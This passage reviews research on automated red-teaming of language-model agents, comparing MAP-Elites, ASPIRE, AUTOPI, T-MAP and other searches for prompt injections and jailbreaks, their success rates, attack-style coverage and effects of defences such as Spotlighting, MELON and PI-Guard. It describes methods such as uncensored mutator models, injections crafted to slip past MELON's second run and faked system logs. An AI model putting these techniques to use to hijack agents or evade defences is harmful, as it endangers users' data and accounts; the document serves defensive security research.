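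Santos, Julia and Nascimento (2025), in *Diverse Prompts*, ran MAP-Elites on harmless prompts. A grammar assembles each prompt from parts, such as a role, worked examples and an instruction to reason in steps. The grid has 25 cells, defined by the number of examples and reasoning steps. They compared MAP-Elites with random sampling on seven reasoning tasks and four small language models, for 28 comparisons in total. Fitness was the share of 50 questions that the model answered correctly, and a cell counted as covered if it held a prompt that scored above 55%.

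MAP-Elites covered more cells than random sampling in 21 of 28 comparisons, the same number in 5 and fewer in 2. Its average coverage was 69%, compared with 51% for random sampling, a difference of about four cells out of 25. Only 7 of the 28 differences were statistically significant, all of them on two of the seven tasks. On a logic task both methods covered 20% of the cells, because only prompts without examples did well there and the other cells had no good prompts to find.

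The threshold for a good prompt was also low. Most tasks have two possible answers, and random guessing scores above 55% on 50 questions about 24% of the time. Some covered cells therefore hold prompts that passed by chance, and a method that makes more attempts in a cell finds more of them.

The gap between an archive and random generation could be larger or smaller for attacks than it was for Santos and colleagues. Their generator already produced valid prompts in most cells, which left little for evolution to add. Random prompts rarely succeed against a well-defended model, so breeding from partial successes may matter more. It may also matter less, since a capable language model can write a prompt for a requested cell without any parent. The fair control for an attack archive is the same language model, asked for each cell in turn with the same number of attempts and no access to earlier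 prompts.

### From jailbreaks to injections

The grid can be used for prompt injection by replacing risk categories with payload goals. The rewriting step can also be reused, with two changes. The rewriting model must leave the attacker's address or file name intact, or a successful hijack would not deliver the data. These fixed strings also make every child resemble its parent, so a similarity filter should replace the goal with a placeholder before comparing the texts.

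Success is easier to judge for prompt injections than for jailbreaks. Much of the uncertainty in the jailbreak results comes from deciding whether a text is harmful, and two classifiers differed by a factor of eight on that question. For an injection, a program can check the outcome directly, such as whether an email was sent. Pairwise comparison may still help with failed attacks, where a judge could pick which of two transcripts came closer to the goal.

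These success rates don't carry over to prompt injection. A jailbreak asks a model for something it was trained to refuse, whereas an injected request, such as forwarding a file, can be ordinary, and the mistake is following instructions from the wrong party. Styles that soften a refusal, such as fiction and role play, may therefore matter less for injections than styles that fake the source of a message. An injection must also divert the agent from the user's task and get it through several tool calls, while a jailbreak only has to produce text. Because an injection attacker usually has a specific goal, Rainbow Teaming's 7 to 41 behaviours out of 100 are a closer parallel than its 92% success rate.

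Testing an injection also takes more computation than testing a jailbreak, because it requires running the whole agent. Rainbow Teaming's filter discarded about 24% of at least 32,000 candidates, leaving about 24,000 to test. At ten runs per candidate, an injection search of the same size would take about 240,000 agent runs for a single grid.

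## Experiments with MAP-Elites against injection defences and tool-using agents

Most researchers who have run MAP-Elites against injection defences or tool-using agents used its archive to seek a higher attack success rate (ASR). Their results are therefore mainly evidence about whether variety helps a search find stronger attacks. They are weaker evidence about whether the finished archive is a useful map, because some of these searches stop at the first success and sort candidates by features that a developer can't act on.

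### Islands, elites and a language model

The evolutionary search that Nasr and colleagues ran on AgentDojo works on one scenario at a time, keeping the payload goal and host context fixed and changing only the planted text. A controller stores past candidates and picks which ones to build on, a language model called the mutator writes new candidates, and a scorer tries each one on the agent and grades the result.

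The controller combines MAP-Elites with islands, which are populations that evolve separately so that one early success can't take over the search. The grid sorts candidates by length and diversity, neither of which describes how a text makes the agent comply. A fake tool result and an appeal to authority can land in the same cell if they have similar length and diversity, and the search then discards one of them. Nasr and colleagues took this design from OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, which uses a language model to improve computer programs.

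The mutator is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with its largest reasoning budget. Its fixed instructions contain the attacker's goal and the tool calls the agent should make. Each request adds a sample of past attempts, some random and some elite, with their scores and comments. The search sends the agent up to 800 queries per scenario.

The benchmark's own yes-or-no check doesn't measure partial progress, so Nasr and colleagues had a second model, the critic, read the agent's output, write comments and give a score from 1 to 10. They also checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none merely exploited the scoring.

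### Results by target model

The tests used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo's office, Slack and travel environments. Each entry below gives the attack success rate (ASR) per scenario, first for the benchmark's standard fixed template and then for the search. The spotlighting defence marks off part of the input with delimiters.

| Target model | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
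| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 21% → 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 25% → 100% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% → 96% | 1% → 99% | 4% → 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% → 75% | 0% → 47% | 0% → 69% |

The paper's summary reports attack success rates over 95% against both defences, where static attacks scored as low as 1%. This fits three of the four models. The 1% comes from Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama trained to resist injections, with Spotlighting added. The fixed template already succeeded against Gemini and ordinary Llama in more than a fifth of scenarios, so the contrast there is smaller.

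The search fell well short of 95% success on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. Spotlighting seems to have helped that model, since attack success dropped from 75% to 47% when it was added. Nasr and colleagues expect that several parallel searches per scenario would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't run them.

### How much of this the archive explains

Nasr and colleagues compared the archive with only one alternative, a simple evolutionary search that keeps all candidates in a single database. Islands with MAP-Elites worked better "on a few settings", so they used this combination for everything else without tuning it. They published no figures for the comparison and don't believe the choice of evolutionary algorithm has a large effect.

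The speed of the attack supports that view. In scenarios that the search eventually broke, the median number of queries before the first success was 13 for undefended Gemini and 14 for undefended Llama. If each round produces eight candidates, as the paper seems to mean, the typical first success came in the second round. The archive then held very few attacks, so the search had hardly any variety to draw on. These early successes probably came mostly from Gemini's ability to rewrite a text after one round of comments.

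An archive has more time to affect the search when the target is harder. Against GPT-5 Mini protected by MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time and looks for suspicious tool calls, the median was 110 queries. This would be the natural place to compare the grid with a plain database, but the paper reports no such comparison. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, which doesn't fit well with steady progress through stepping stones, though a stronger selection rule might have kept them improving.

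Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search reached a 76% attack success rate when the mutator knew nothing about the defence. When Nasr and colleagues gave it the MELON paper's method and implementation, the rate rose to 95%, because the mutator began writing injections that behave differently in the defence's second run. These results are evidence for giving the mutator better information about the defence, but not for improving the archive.

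The search produced attacks in varied styles, including encodings, several languages, data formats such as JSON, and disguises such as faked system logs. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among them. They didn't label or count the styles, so nobody can tell whether the grid widened the range or whether Gemini would have produced the same styles without it.

Using several separate attackers may help. In the 29 scenarios that both the search and the human contestants attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the best person who tried them all succeeded in 75%. The contestants reached 100% only when their results were pooled. The search had one run per scenario and its results varied a lot between runs, so restarts might close some of the gap with the pooled contestants.

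### The same design with a smaller mutator

In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind ASPIRE, built a similar attacker on OpenEvolve to test their own defence. Their appendix gives nearly every setting, so readers can see how much the archive could contribute to the search.

The attacker has a budget of 200 agent runs per scenario. It starts from the plain text of the attacker's goal and writes four new candidates at a time. There are two islands, each with a grid of five ranges of length by five ranges of diversity, and a shared list of the 25 best candidates. To choose a parent, the search:

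- draws at random from the current island 20% of the time;
- draws from the shared list of best candidates 70% of the time;
- draws from the island with a preference for high scores 10% of the time.

Unlike basic MAP-Elites, this version mostly breeds from winners, which makes it closer to a single-objective search. The islands also rarely exchange candidates. With 200 runs at four per generation, each island gets about 25 generations, and strong candidates migrate only every tenth generation, so migration happens at most twice in a scenario.

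A small model, Qwen3-4B, writes the attacks and grades each attempt from 0 to 10. A confirmed success always gets 10, and a score of 7 to 9 means that the agent took strong steps towards the attacker's goal without completing it. The search stops at the first success, so it never produces a complete map. He, Wang and colleagues used a copy of the model with its refusals removed, because a safety-trained model refuses to write injections and gives every attempt a zero, so the search has no basis for selecting among them.

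They compared it with five other attackers that can observe only the agent's behaviour. The middle column below is an average calculated from their separate results for seven published defences.

| Attacker | Search settings per scenario | Qwen3-4B, no defence | Qwen3-4B, seven defences | Llama 3.1 8B, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands with MAP-Elites | 200 agent runs | 57.5% | 41.8% | 35.0% |
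| AutoInject (trained model) | 260 queries | 35.0% | 30.7% | 17.5% |
| Strategy (population search) | 3 generations, population of 8 | 32.5% | 23.6% | 2.5% |
| TAP (tree search) | 5 levels, 5 candidates kept at each | 25.0% | 17.9% | 20.0% |
| PISmith (trained model) | 80 queries | 25.0% | 16.1% | 5.0% |
| RL-Hammer (trained model) | 80 queries | 17.5% | 13.6% | 5.0% |

The MAP-Elites attacker had the highest ASR in 17 of 18 combinations of target model and defence and tied for the highest in the other. The 18 include tests with no defence and with the team's own. Each test used only 40 scenarios, though, and in five of the 17 the attacker led by a single scenario. It also had a larger budget than most rivals, but AutoInject had more queries and still did worse, so budget can't be the whole explanation. The six attackers differ in almost everything else as well, and none is the same search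 without its grid, so the results support the complete attacker but not the archive in particular.

He, Wang and colleagues picked 40 scenarios in which at least one of a few fixed templates already worked against the undefended model. Trying those templates in turn would therefore have broken all 40, while the search broke 23 on Qwen and 14 on Llama. The comparison is unfair to the search because the selection favours the templates, but it does suggest starting the archive from several templates in different styles instead of from one plain request.

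The same selection affects another of the paper's comparisons. On Qwen, the strongest static attack averaged 21.7% over the seven defences and the strongest adaptive attack averaged 41.8%. The static attacks ran on all 420 scenarios but the adaptive ones ran only on the 40 vulnerable scenarios, so part of the gap may come from easier scenarios.

Nasr and colleagues' version succeeded in every scenario against two undefended models, while this one reached 57.5% at best, even on scenarios chosen for being vulnerable. This version had a quarter of the budget, but the earlier searches usually needed fewer than 20 queries against those models. The mutator, a 4-billion-parameter model instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, is a more likely cause, but this is a guess because the target models also differ.

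### T-MAP's grid and its feedback

*T-MAP* (March 2026) includes a better-controlled test of what breeding across cells adds. It attacks agents that use tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to outside services. Its attacks are user prompts rather than planted text, so the results concern a kind of jailbreak that leads the agent to take actions.

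The grid crosses eight types of risk, such as leaking data or causing property loss, with eight attack styles, such as role play or fictional framing, which makes 64 cells. A judge model reads the whole run and assigns one of four levels:

- 0, refused: the agent makes no tool calls;
- 1, error: it makes tool calls, but they fail;
- 2, weak success: the calls work, but the harmful goal is only partly complete;
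- 3, realised: the agent completes the harmful goal through its tools.

The search first fills every cell with a prompt written from scratch. Each later step then works as follows:

1. The program picks a parent from the cells whose prompt got past refusal, and a target cell at random from the whole grid.
2. A language model reads both runs. It writes down what made the parent work and what held the target cell's current prompt back. The paper calls this cross-diagnosis.
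3. The mutator rewrites the target cell's prompt using both notes and the tool-call graph, a record of which tool calls have followed one another successfully.
4. The agent runs the new prompt, which replaces the old one if it reaches a higher level. If the levels are equal, the judge compares the two runs.
5. The program adds the new run's tool calls to the graph.

For every pair of consecutive calls, the graph stores how often the step succeeded or failed, and why it failed. For example, searching messages after listing channels may have worked nine times out of ten, while posting to a channel straight away has usually failed for lack of permission. The mutator can then write a prompt that leads the agent to list channels and search messages. All cells share this record, so a failure in one cell can save attempts in another.

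### Breeding across cells against refining within them

The experiments used five environments: a code runner, Slack, Gmail, a web browser and a file system. The target was GPT-5 Mini, and the attacker and judge were DeepSeek-V3.2. Every method except the zero-shot baseline had 300 prompts per environment. The percentages below are shares of the 64 prompts in the final archive, averaged over the five environments.

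| Method | What a new prompt builds on | Refused | Realised | Distinct successful tool sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Nothing, one prompt per cell | 87.8% | 1.9% | 1.2 |
| Repeated attempts | Nothing | 63.1% | 10.0% | 6.0 |
| Refinement within a cell | The cell's own last run | 50.3% | 15.6% | 9.2 |
| Standard archive evolution | A successful prompt from another cell | 23.1% | 32.5% | 12.8 |
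| T-MAP | Cross-diagnosis and the tool-call graph | 12.5% | 57.8% | 21.8 |

Standard evolution, modelled on Rainbow Teaming, rewrites prompts from other cells without feedback on what the agent did, while refinement within a cell uses the judge's explanation of why the last attempt failed. Standard evolution produced twice as many realised attacks despite having less feedback. This is the closest published comparison on agents to a direct test of stepping stones, and the result supports them.

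Standard evolution's advantage over refinement within a cell shrank when the experiment was repeated with three random seeds. Averaged over the five environments, the published means are about 22% for standard evolution and 15% for refinement. Most of the remaining lead comes from the code runner and the file system. Refinement did better in the browser, at 6.2% against 1.6%, and the two were nearly level in Gmail. T-MAP's average stayed at about 55% and it led in all five environments, so its advantage over the baselines is much more secure than standard evolution's advantage over refinement.

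In an experiment that removed parts of T-MAP, the full system realised 58.4% of its attacks. Removing the tool-call graph lowered that share to 45.7% and raised the share of runs that ended in errors from 11% to 20%. Removing cross-diagnosis lowered the share of realised attacks to 49.8% and raised refusals from 12% to 16%. The paper doesn't test a search that keeps the graph and the diagnosis but never looks outside its own cell, so it is unclear how much of T-MAP's strength depends on having an archive.

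T-MAP passes a short description of why a prompt worked from one cell to another, and the mutator doesn't receive the parent's text. This may explain why its prompts share less wording than those of standard evolution (a Self-BLEU of 0.25 against 0.45). It also fits the suspicion that when a language model does the rewriting, a parent mainly contributes information. If so, a written list of lessons might replace an archive, at least for raising success.

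T-MAP produced 1.7 times as many distinct tool sequences as standard evolution, but its realised share was also 1.8 times as high. A comparison at an equal number of successes might therefore show little difference in variety.

The choice of attacker model had a large effect, as it did in the injection searches. On the code runner, T-MAP realised 56.2% of its attacks with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the attacker and 18.8% with Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model. This drop is larger than the average drop from removing either of T-MAP's own components. Some models wrote weaker prompts, and others refused more often to write attacks.

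Only part of this should carry over to prompt injection, because much of the improvement from one method to the next came from fewer refusals. The tool-call graph looks more useful, since a hijacked agent also has to complete a chain of calls. A developer could build the graph from test logs, but an outsider who plants text couldn't, because they never see the run.

### How much a single run can mislead

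Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, tested another archive method, Go-Explore, on an agent built on GPT-4o-mini. Go-Explore, which comes from research on games, stores the situations a program has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there. In this study, each situation was a state of the agent's conversation. The malicious instructions were in files prepared beforehand, and the search varied the requests that led the agent to read them. The agent had 12 tools, including email, file access and a command line.

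The study reports 28 runs and attributes an eightfold spread in results to random seeds. The main experiment compared two ways of deciding whether two states are the same. One used only the names of the tools called, and the other also used their arguments, their outputs and recent user messages. The study counted any episode that set off the security detector as a finding.

| Random seed | 42 | 123 | 456 | 789 | 1337 | Mean |
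|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names only | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Full description | 16 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4.6 |

The eightfold figure compares the two methods at seed 42, where the full description produced 16 findings and the other method 2. It isn't a ratio between seeds, which range from 0 to 16 findings for the full description. The warning is still sound, because someone who ran only seed 42 would conclude that the full description is eight times better, yet over the other four seeds each method found seven in total. By the usual rule of thumb for sample sizes, confirming a difference as large as the one between the two means would take about 40 runs of each method.

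The same problem undermines the study's other results, nearly all of which rest on seed 42. Bhatt and colleagues report that bonus points for progress towards a real attack cut findings by 94%, from 16 to 1. But 16 was the highest count from any seed without the bonus, and the other seeds gave 0, 1, 4 and 2, so a result of 1 is unremarkable. The fall in tool calls from 84 to 7 is better evidence that the bonus hurt exploration. Between 70% and 90% of findings were false alarms, in which the detector reacted to a pattern that no injection had caused.

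When the agent refused, it made no tool calls, so states defined by tool use looked identical and 96% of the different attack attempts fell into one cell of the archive. A descriptor based on the agent's behaviour can therefore fail to separate different attacks on the agents that are hardest to break.

Bhatt and colleagues also tested plain repetition by running up to 100 independent agents with different seeds. The number of attack types levelled off at four with about 20 agents, while the number of attacks kept rising and reached 54 with 100 agents. Independent restarts are an easy way to get some variety, so an archive should have to beat them on the same budget.

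This is why the lack of repeated runs in the injection studies matters. He, Wang and colleagues list a single random seed for their MAP-Elites attacker, and Nasr and colleagues chose theirs after an informal comparison in a setting where runs varied widely. In T-MAP, standard evolution's result fell from 32.5% to about 22% when measured over three seeds, which suggests how far off one run can be.

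### No full archive for planted text turned up

None of these systems sorts indirect prompt injections by attack style, payload goal and host context together, and one search of the preprint literature found no MAP-Elites system that does. The nearest matches were two jailbreak archives, from Mitra's first study and Mitra's study of the Gemma models, which sort attacks by strategy and encoding. T-MAP adds tools and real actions but uses no planted text, so it has no host context to sort by.

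That search is weak evidence of a gap. It missed ASPIRE, which records all three features for planted text, so it could also have missed a full archive.

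## Experiments that count distinct ways to break an agent

ASPIRE and AUTOPI both attack tool-using agents with planted text and report how many different attacks worked as well as how often attacks worked. They come closer than any earlier experiment to testing variety as an end in itself, though neither is strictly MAP-Elites.

ASPIRE keeps a grid, whose cells are combinations of payload goal, attack style and host context, and steers new tests towards combinations that have not yet succeeded. It drops the elites, because it has no score for deciding whether one attack replaces another. Each cell is untested, failed, partly successful or confirmed. The grid grows during the search when ASPIRE adds new goals.

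AUTOPI uses the 132 sub-techniques in its copy of the PIAtlas taxonomy as a fixed list of cells and tries to write an attack for each one. It does not keep a quality-diversity archive, because it searches each scenario separately and normally stops at the first success. Damianakis and Psounis build their map afterwards by labelling the successes from the whole benchmark.

### How ASPIRE chooses what to test

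After inspecting the agent's tools, ASPIRE builds what He and colleagues call a behaviour graph, a record of the routes by which planted text could lead to harm. One route for an office assistant runs from a calendar entry through the calendar tool into the model's input, then through the model's plan to the email tool and a sent message. For each step, the graph records the evidence from past tests and a status, such as untested, supported or blocked. In the paper's example, the agent read the planted entry in 4 of 4 tests and sent the email in 2 of them. A request for confirmation blocked a second route, and a third, into the agent's memory, was still untested.

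In each round, ASPIRE gives a summary of the graph to two language-model prompts, called the Explore and Exploit experts, which propose up to eight tests each. Explore works only on payload goals that have never succeeded. It spreads its tests over several goals and normally reserves one for a goal it has just invented. Exploit works only on goals that have succeeded. Its first choice is to repeat a successful goal and style in a new host context, and its second is to try a new style for a successful goal. This resembles mutation in MAP-Elites, since ASPIRE changes one feature of a successful attack and files the result under a new combination, but it reuses the attack's plan and not its wording.

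Each proposal is a test skeleton that names a goal, a style and a context but contains no text. A separate prompt is used to write the payload and an ordinary-looking user request that will make the agent read it. He et al. separate these steps so that the search doesn't just reword one attack.

ASPIRE records where each failed test stopped. If the agent never read the planted text, a later test changes where the text is planted or the request. If the agent read the text and ignored it, the next test changes the user's request. If the agent called the right tool with an invented product number, the next test uses a real one from the environment.

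Another of these rules probably leaves gaps in the map. When the agent refuses on safety grounds, ASPIRE prioritizes moving to another host context over trying a new style in the same one. The rule comes from earlier runs in which a new style failed 23 times out of 23 after a refusal in Slack. In the banking environment, though, new styles failed only 14 times out of 22. ASPIRE may therefore leave styles untested where the agent resists, even though developers would learn the most from testing them there.

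### When ASPIRE counts a vulnerability

An attack counts as a success only if it passes fixed checks in code. The agent must have called the relevant tool with real arguments, the expected effect, such as a sent message, must have happened, and the transcript must link that effect to the planted text. A language model reads the transcript to explain where a failed test stopped, but it can't change the result of the checks. Calling the tool without changing anything counts as partial success. Planting text in the agent's memory can count as a full success even before it does harm, because it can change later decisions.

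A combination of goal, style and place needs only one success to be confirmed. He and colleagues describe the Exploit expert as reproducing confirmed vulnerabilities, but they instruct it to skip any combination that has already worked. Most entries in the map therefore probably rest on a single run, and the count may mix attacks that work nearly every time with attacks that worked once by chance.

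The count also depends on how ASPIRE names payload goals. In the published map of a banking agent, an unauthorised password reset and a complete account lockout are separate goals, although both consist of calling the tool that changes the password. ASPIRE's instructions forbid adding an old goal under a new name, but they did not prevent this near-duplicate.

### One expert against two

He et al. ran the search with each expert alone. The last column below is calculated from the usual settings of eight rounds, eight tests per expert and seven test environments.

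| Experts | Success rate per test | Unique combinations | Most tests possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 45.5% | 24 | 448 |
| Explore only | 40.0% | 81 | 448 |
| Both | 52.4% | 96 | 896 |

The paper doesn't state whether a lone expert received the other's share of the tests. If the lone expert didn't, the full system ran twice as many tests, which may explain why it found 15 more combinations than Explore alone. The columns may also cover different environments. The 52.4% is an average over AgentDojo's four environments, while the 96 combinations seem to include three more environments from AgentDyn.

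A difference in budget doesn't explain the gap between 81 and 24 combinations, since the two lone experts presumably had the same number of tests. But the gap doesn't show how a search for success alone would perform, because the Exploit-only version was still meant to find variety. Its instructions discouraged repeating successes because this inflates the success rate without adding to the map. It was also limited to the candidates from the first inspection, which left little room for variety. A search for success alone might have found more or fewer than 24 combinations.

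Replacing both experts with one general prompt also lowered the success rate on AgentDojo, from 52.4% to 34.7%. Removing the behaviour graph lowered it to 0.0% in every environment. He and colleagues conclude that language models can't find multi-step attacks without such a graph. A simpler explanation is that the experts may have had almost nothing valid to choose without the graph, because their instructions make them pick tests from lists that the program derives from it.

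ASPIRE also carries general lessons from one run to the next, such as the rule about refusals. This memory raised the success rate from 45.0% to 52.4% on AgentDojo. The paper doesn't specify whether the lone experts had the memory. If they didn't, Exploit alone (45.5%) should be compared with both experts without memory (45.0%), and the second expert didn't raise the success rate. Switching the attacker's language model to GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, lowered the success rate on AgentDojo to 25.9%, a larger effect than any of these other changes had except removing the graph.

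### How varied the vulnerabilities are

He and colleagues measured how evenly the confirmed vulnerabilities spread over attack styles and payload goals, for four attacker models:

| Attacker model | Goals, entropy | Goals, Gini-Simpson | Styles, entropy | Styles, Gini-Simpson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.903 | 0.736 | 0.775 | 0.674 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.874 | 0.709 | 0.765 | 0.665 |
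| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.770 | 0.623 | 0.794 | 0.680 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.593 | 0.475 | 0.768 | 0.663 |

The spread over goals changes a lot with the attacker, but the spread over styles hardly changes, possibly because the successes show only six styles in all. Flash-Lite had the highest success rate of the four attackers on AgentDyn, 42.3%, and the least variety in goals, so a tester who chose an attacker by its success rate there would have found the narrowest set of harms.

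The entropy of 0.903 measures balance among about five broad kinds of harm, not among the 43 payload goals that ASPIRE reached. By the formulas in the paper, an entropy of 0.903 and a Gini-Simpson index of 0.736 can occur together only if there are five categories. The paper doesn't name them.

Coverage of the agent's tools is also uneven. ASPIRE got attacks in through 60 of the 61 tools that read outside content, the paper's headline figure of 98.4%. It triggered 52 of the 90 tools that change something, or 58%. On AgentDyn, where a harmful action often needs several earlier steps, it triggered 27 of 63. Some of the remaining 36 may be safe, or the search may have been too short to reach them.

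### What three defences removed

He and colleagues then repeated the search against agents defended by Spotlighting, MELON or PI-Guard, a classifier that screens incoming text.

| Defence | Success rate, AgentDojo | Success rate, AgentDyn | Payload goals | Host contexts | Unique combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 37.8% | 43 | 40 | 96 |
| Spotlighting | 45.9% | 36.3% | 40 | 36 | 89 |
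| MELON | 51.0% | 30.6% | 37 | 34 | 78 |
| PI-Guard | 42.0% | 29.8% | 38 | 35 | 84 |

PI-Guard lowered the attack success rate most on both benchmarks. MELON removed the most combinations, 18 of 96, but left the success rate on AgentDojo almost unchanged. A developer would choose PI-Guard based on success rate alone, but might choose MELON to reduce the number of combinations that work. All six attack styles still worked at least once against every defence.

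The ranking is uncertain because MELON and PI-Guard differ by six combinations and each search seems to have run once. Spotlighting, though a defense, raised the attack success rate in AgentDojo's office suite from 35.4% to 47.7%, and the number of action tools that ASPIRE exploited rose from 52 to 58. He and colleagues suggest that Spotlighting's markers around untrusted text may help the model read the planted text, or that clear refusals steer the search to better targets. The higher success rate could also be due to chance. With 128 tests per environment, a rise of 12 points is about two standard errors, and one change of that size is expected among 21 comparisons.

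Each defended agent also faced a new search, so the 78 combinations that beat MELON may not all be among the original 96. Replaying the original 96 attacks on each defended agent, alongside the new search, would show which weaknesses the defence closed and which the new search missed.

### Why ASPIRE's success rates can't be compared with its rivals'

He and colleagues compared ASPIRE with three other automated attackers. Against Gemini 3.7 Flash, none of the three succeeded in more than 0.7% of tests on either benchmark, while ASPIRE reached 52.4% on AgentDojo. One of the three, VeriGrey, was effective against the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaging 67.8% on AgentDojo by a slightly different measure of success.

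The main difference is that ASPIRE writes the user's request, and for some goals that request tells the agent to act. The other methods had to attack the benchmark's fixed tasks, which may ask only for a summary. In the Slack case with the planted channel title, the user asked the agent to look for pending onboarding records and complete the remaining tasks. An agent that then invites a stranger has trusted the wrong text, but it was also following the user's instruction to act on whatever it found.

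The wording of the user's request strongly affects how often injections work. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted user tasks by how much the user leaves open. Attacks succeeded much more often when the user named no action and deferred to the content than when the user specified the action. Ma and colleagues add that real users often leave details to the agent, so ASPIRE's requests are reasonable for a developer to test. But because the requests differ, 52.4% and 0.7% don't measure the same thing. To compare the search methods, a tester would have to give the rivals ASPIRE's requests or restrict ASPIRE to the benchmark's.

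### AUTOPI's seed, sweep and refinement

AUTOPI avoids this problem by keeping the benchmark's user tasks and payload goals and changing only the planted text. Damianakis and Psounis ran it on 949 AgentDojo scenarios against Qwen3.6-35B, an open-weight model, and used the same model to write the attacks and judge the failures. Each scenario's search has up to three phases.

1. It tries a seed, a fixed text written in advance. On AgentDojo this is the benchmark's standard injection, which broke 10.4% of scenarios by itself.
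2. It sweeps the taxonomy. For each of the 132 sub-techniques, the writing model gets a definition and, for nearly all of them, an example, and writes one short line that uses that sub-technique to ask for the attacker's goal.
3. It refines failed lines. The judge reads the transcript and picks a reason for the failure from a fixed list, such as that the agent treated the text as data. The writing model then tries a different version in the same style, with the judge's reasons and the latest failed versions in view.

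With three refinements per failed line, the full sweep (the "refined sweep") takes at most 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts per scenario. A second strategy, "seed refinement", skips the sweep and makes up to 601 attempts using the seed and rewrites of it. In one Slack scenario, a line written as a fake error message succeeded on the sweep's seventh attempt.

### Three rivals that search for success

Damianakis and Psounis compared AUTOPI with three attackers designed only for attack success. They also wanted to test against other systems, including ASPIRE, but knew of no public code for it, so the two coverage studies have not tested their systems on the same targets.

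CtH, short for Climbing the Hill, is a small language model trained by reinforcement learning. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, set out to solve a problem with training against strong models. The method compares K attempts at the same scenario and learns from the difference between successes and failures, so a group in which every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, teaches the attacker nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance of a useful group is:

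1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

When each group has ten attempts, only about 1% of groups are useful at a success rate of 0.1%, compared with about 40% at 5%. Yin and colleagues therefore trained the attacker first against GPT-5 nano, then against the harder GPT-5.6 Luna and finally against GPT-5.6 Terra. Before each stage, they checked that the attacker already had some success against the next model. The finished attacker broke Terra in 45.0% of AgentDyn scenarios within ten attempts. Skipping Luna cut this to 1.6%, and training on Terra directly gave 0%.

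Yin and colleagues call the intermediate models stepping stones. These are weaker targets, whereas the stepping stones in an archive are weaker attacks of other kinds. A search that does not reward variety can therefore make progress even when its first attacks all fail, if an easier version of the problem exists.

*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents PIMiner, which builds a library of attack strategies as it runs. After each batch of scenarios, a language model adds each successful attack to an existing strategy file if the trick is known, or to a new file if it isn't. Recurring failures narrow a file's stated scope. For a new scenario, PIMiner loads the three most relevant files and revises its attack over several attempts. Together, the library and a shorter memory of recent attempts raised the average success rate by 18 to 20 percentage points over an attacker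 that remembered only the current scenario. This supports the idea that written lessons can serve some of the functions of an archive when the aim is successful attacks.

AutoDojo keeps a leaderboard of past injection texts. At each step, a language model reads the scores, guesses what kind of defence is active and writes one new text. A text's score is the number of different user requests it works for, because the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask. If recent attempts stop improving, a rule forces a change of strategy. AutoDojo therefore uses variety to find better attacks, but it isn't scored on how varied those attacks are.

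### Coverage and success pull apart

For the success rates below, every attacker had the same computing time, including training. That came to 529 attempts per scenario for the refined sweep, 41 for CtH and 32 for PIMiner. The coverage figures come from longer runs, in which the other attackers had more attempts than equal computing time would have allowed.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Techniques (of 34) | Sub-techniques (of 132) | Techniques among 98 successes |
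|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed alone | 10.4% | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| CtH | 84.1% | 21 | 38 | 16.5 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 | 48 | 20.4 |
| AutoDojo | not run on all scenarios | 21 | 38 | 18.9 |
| AUTOPI, seed refinement | 68.2% | 20 | 35 | 14.9 |
| AUTOPI, sweep without refinement | 24.4% | 26 | 54 | 21.3 |
| AUTOPI, refined sweep | 42.9% | 31 | 78 | 22.9 |

The refined sweep reached the most techniques but broke half as many scenarios as CtH. AutoDojo doesn't support the office suite, which holds 560 of the 949 scenarios. On the other three suites, AutoDojo broke 62.2% of the scenarios, the refined sweep 73.6% and CtH 96.9%.

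Comparing methods at equal computing time favors AUTOPI, whose attempts take little computing time because it writes one short line at a time. A tester who pays for each agent run would count attempts instead, and by that measure CtH is far ahead. It broke 42.6% of scenarios on its first attempt, about the same share as the refined sweep broke in 529 attempts. CtH's lead comes partly from its training. PIMiner also had an advantage, since it built its library on AgentDojo scenarios against the same Qwen model.

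The success-only attackers settled on a few techniques. More than 99% of CtH's successful texts claim authority, and 95% argue that the agent has an obligation. PIMiner relies on three techniques, one appearing in 93% of its successful texts and the other two in nearly three quarters. Five techniques each appear in more than three quarters of AutoDojo's successes. In the refined sweep, no technique appears in more than 72% of successes.

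Six techniques worked only for AUTOPI, including encoding the request, switching language and wrapping the request in fiction, and three worked only for the rivals. The rivals together reached 28 techniques, so AUTOPI and the rivals combined broke at least one scenario with each of the 34 techniques in the taxonomy. An empty cell is therefore weak evidence of resistance. Fragmented text, rewording and emotional appeals never succeeded in the refined sweep, and a tester with only those results might have concluded that Qwen resisted them.

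### Does the taxonomy favour its own attacker?

Measuring coverage by PIAtlas techniques may favour an attacker that writes from PIAtlas, so Damianakis and Psounis also compared attackers at equal numbers of successes and by embedding. At 98 successes each, the refined sweep covers 22.9 techniques and PIMiner 20.4, which reduces the sweep's lead from nine techniques to 2.5. CtH has about twice as many total successes as the refined sweep, but its count falls to 16.5 techniques at 98 successes.

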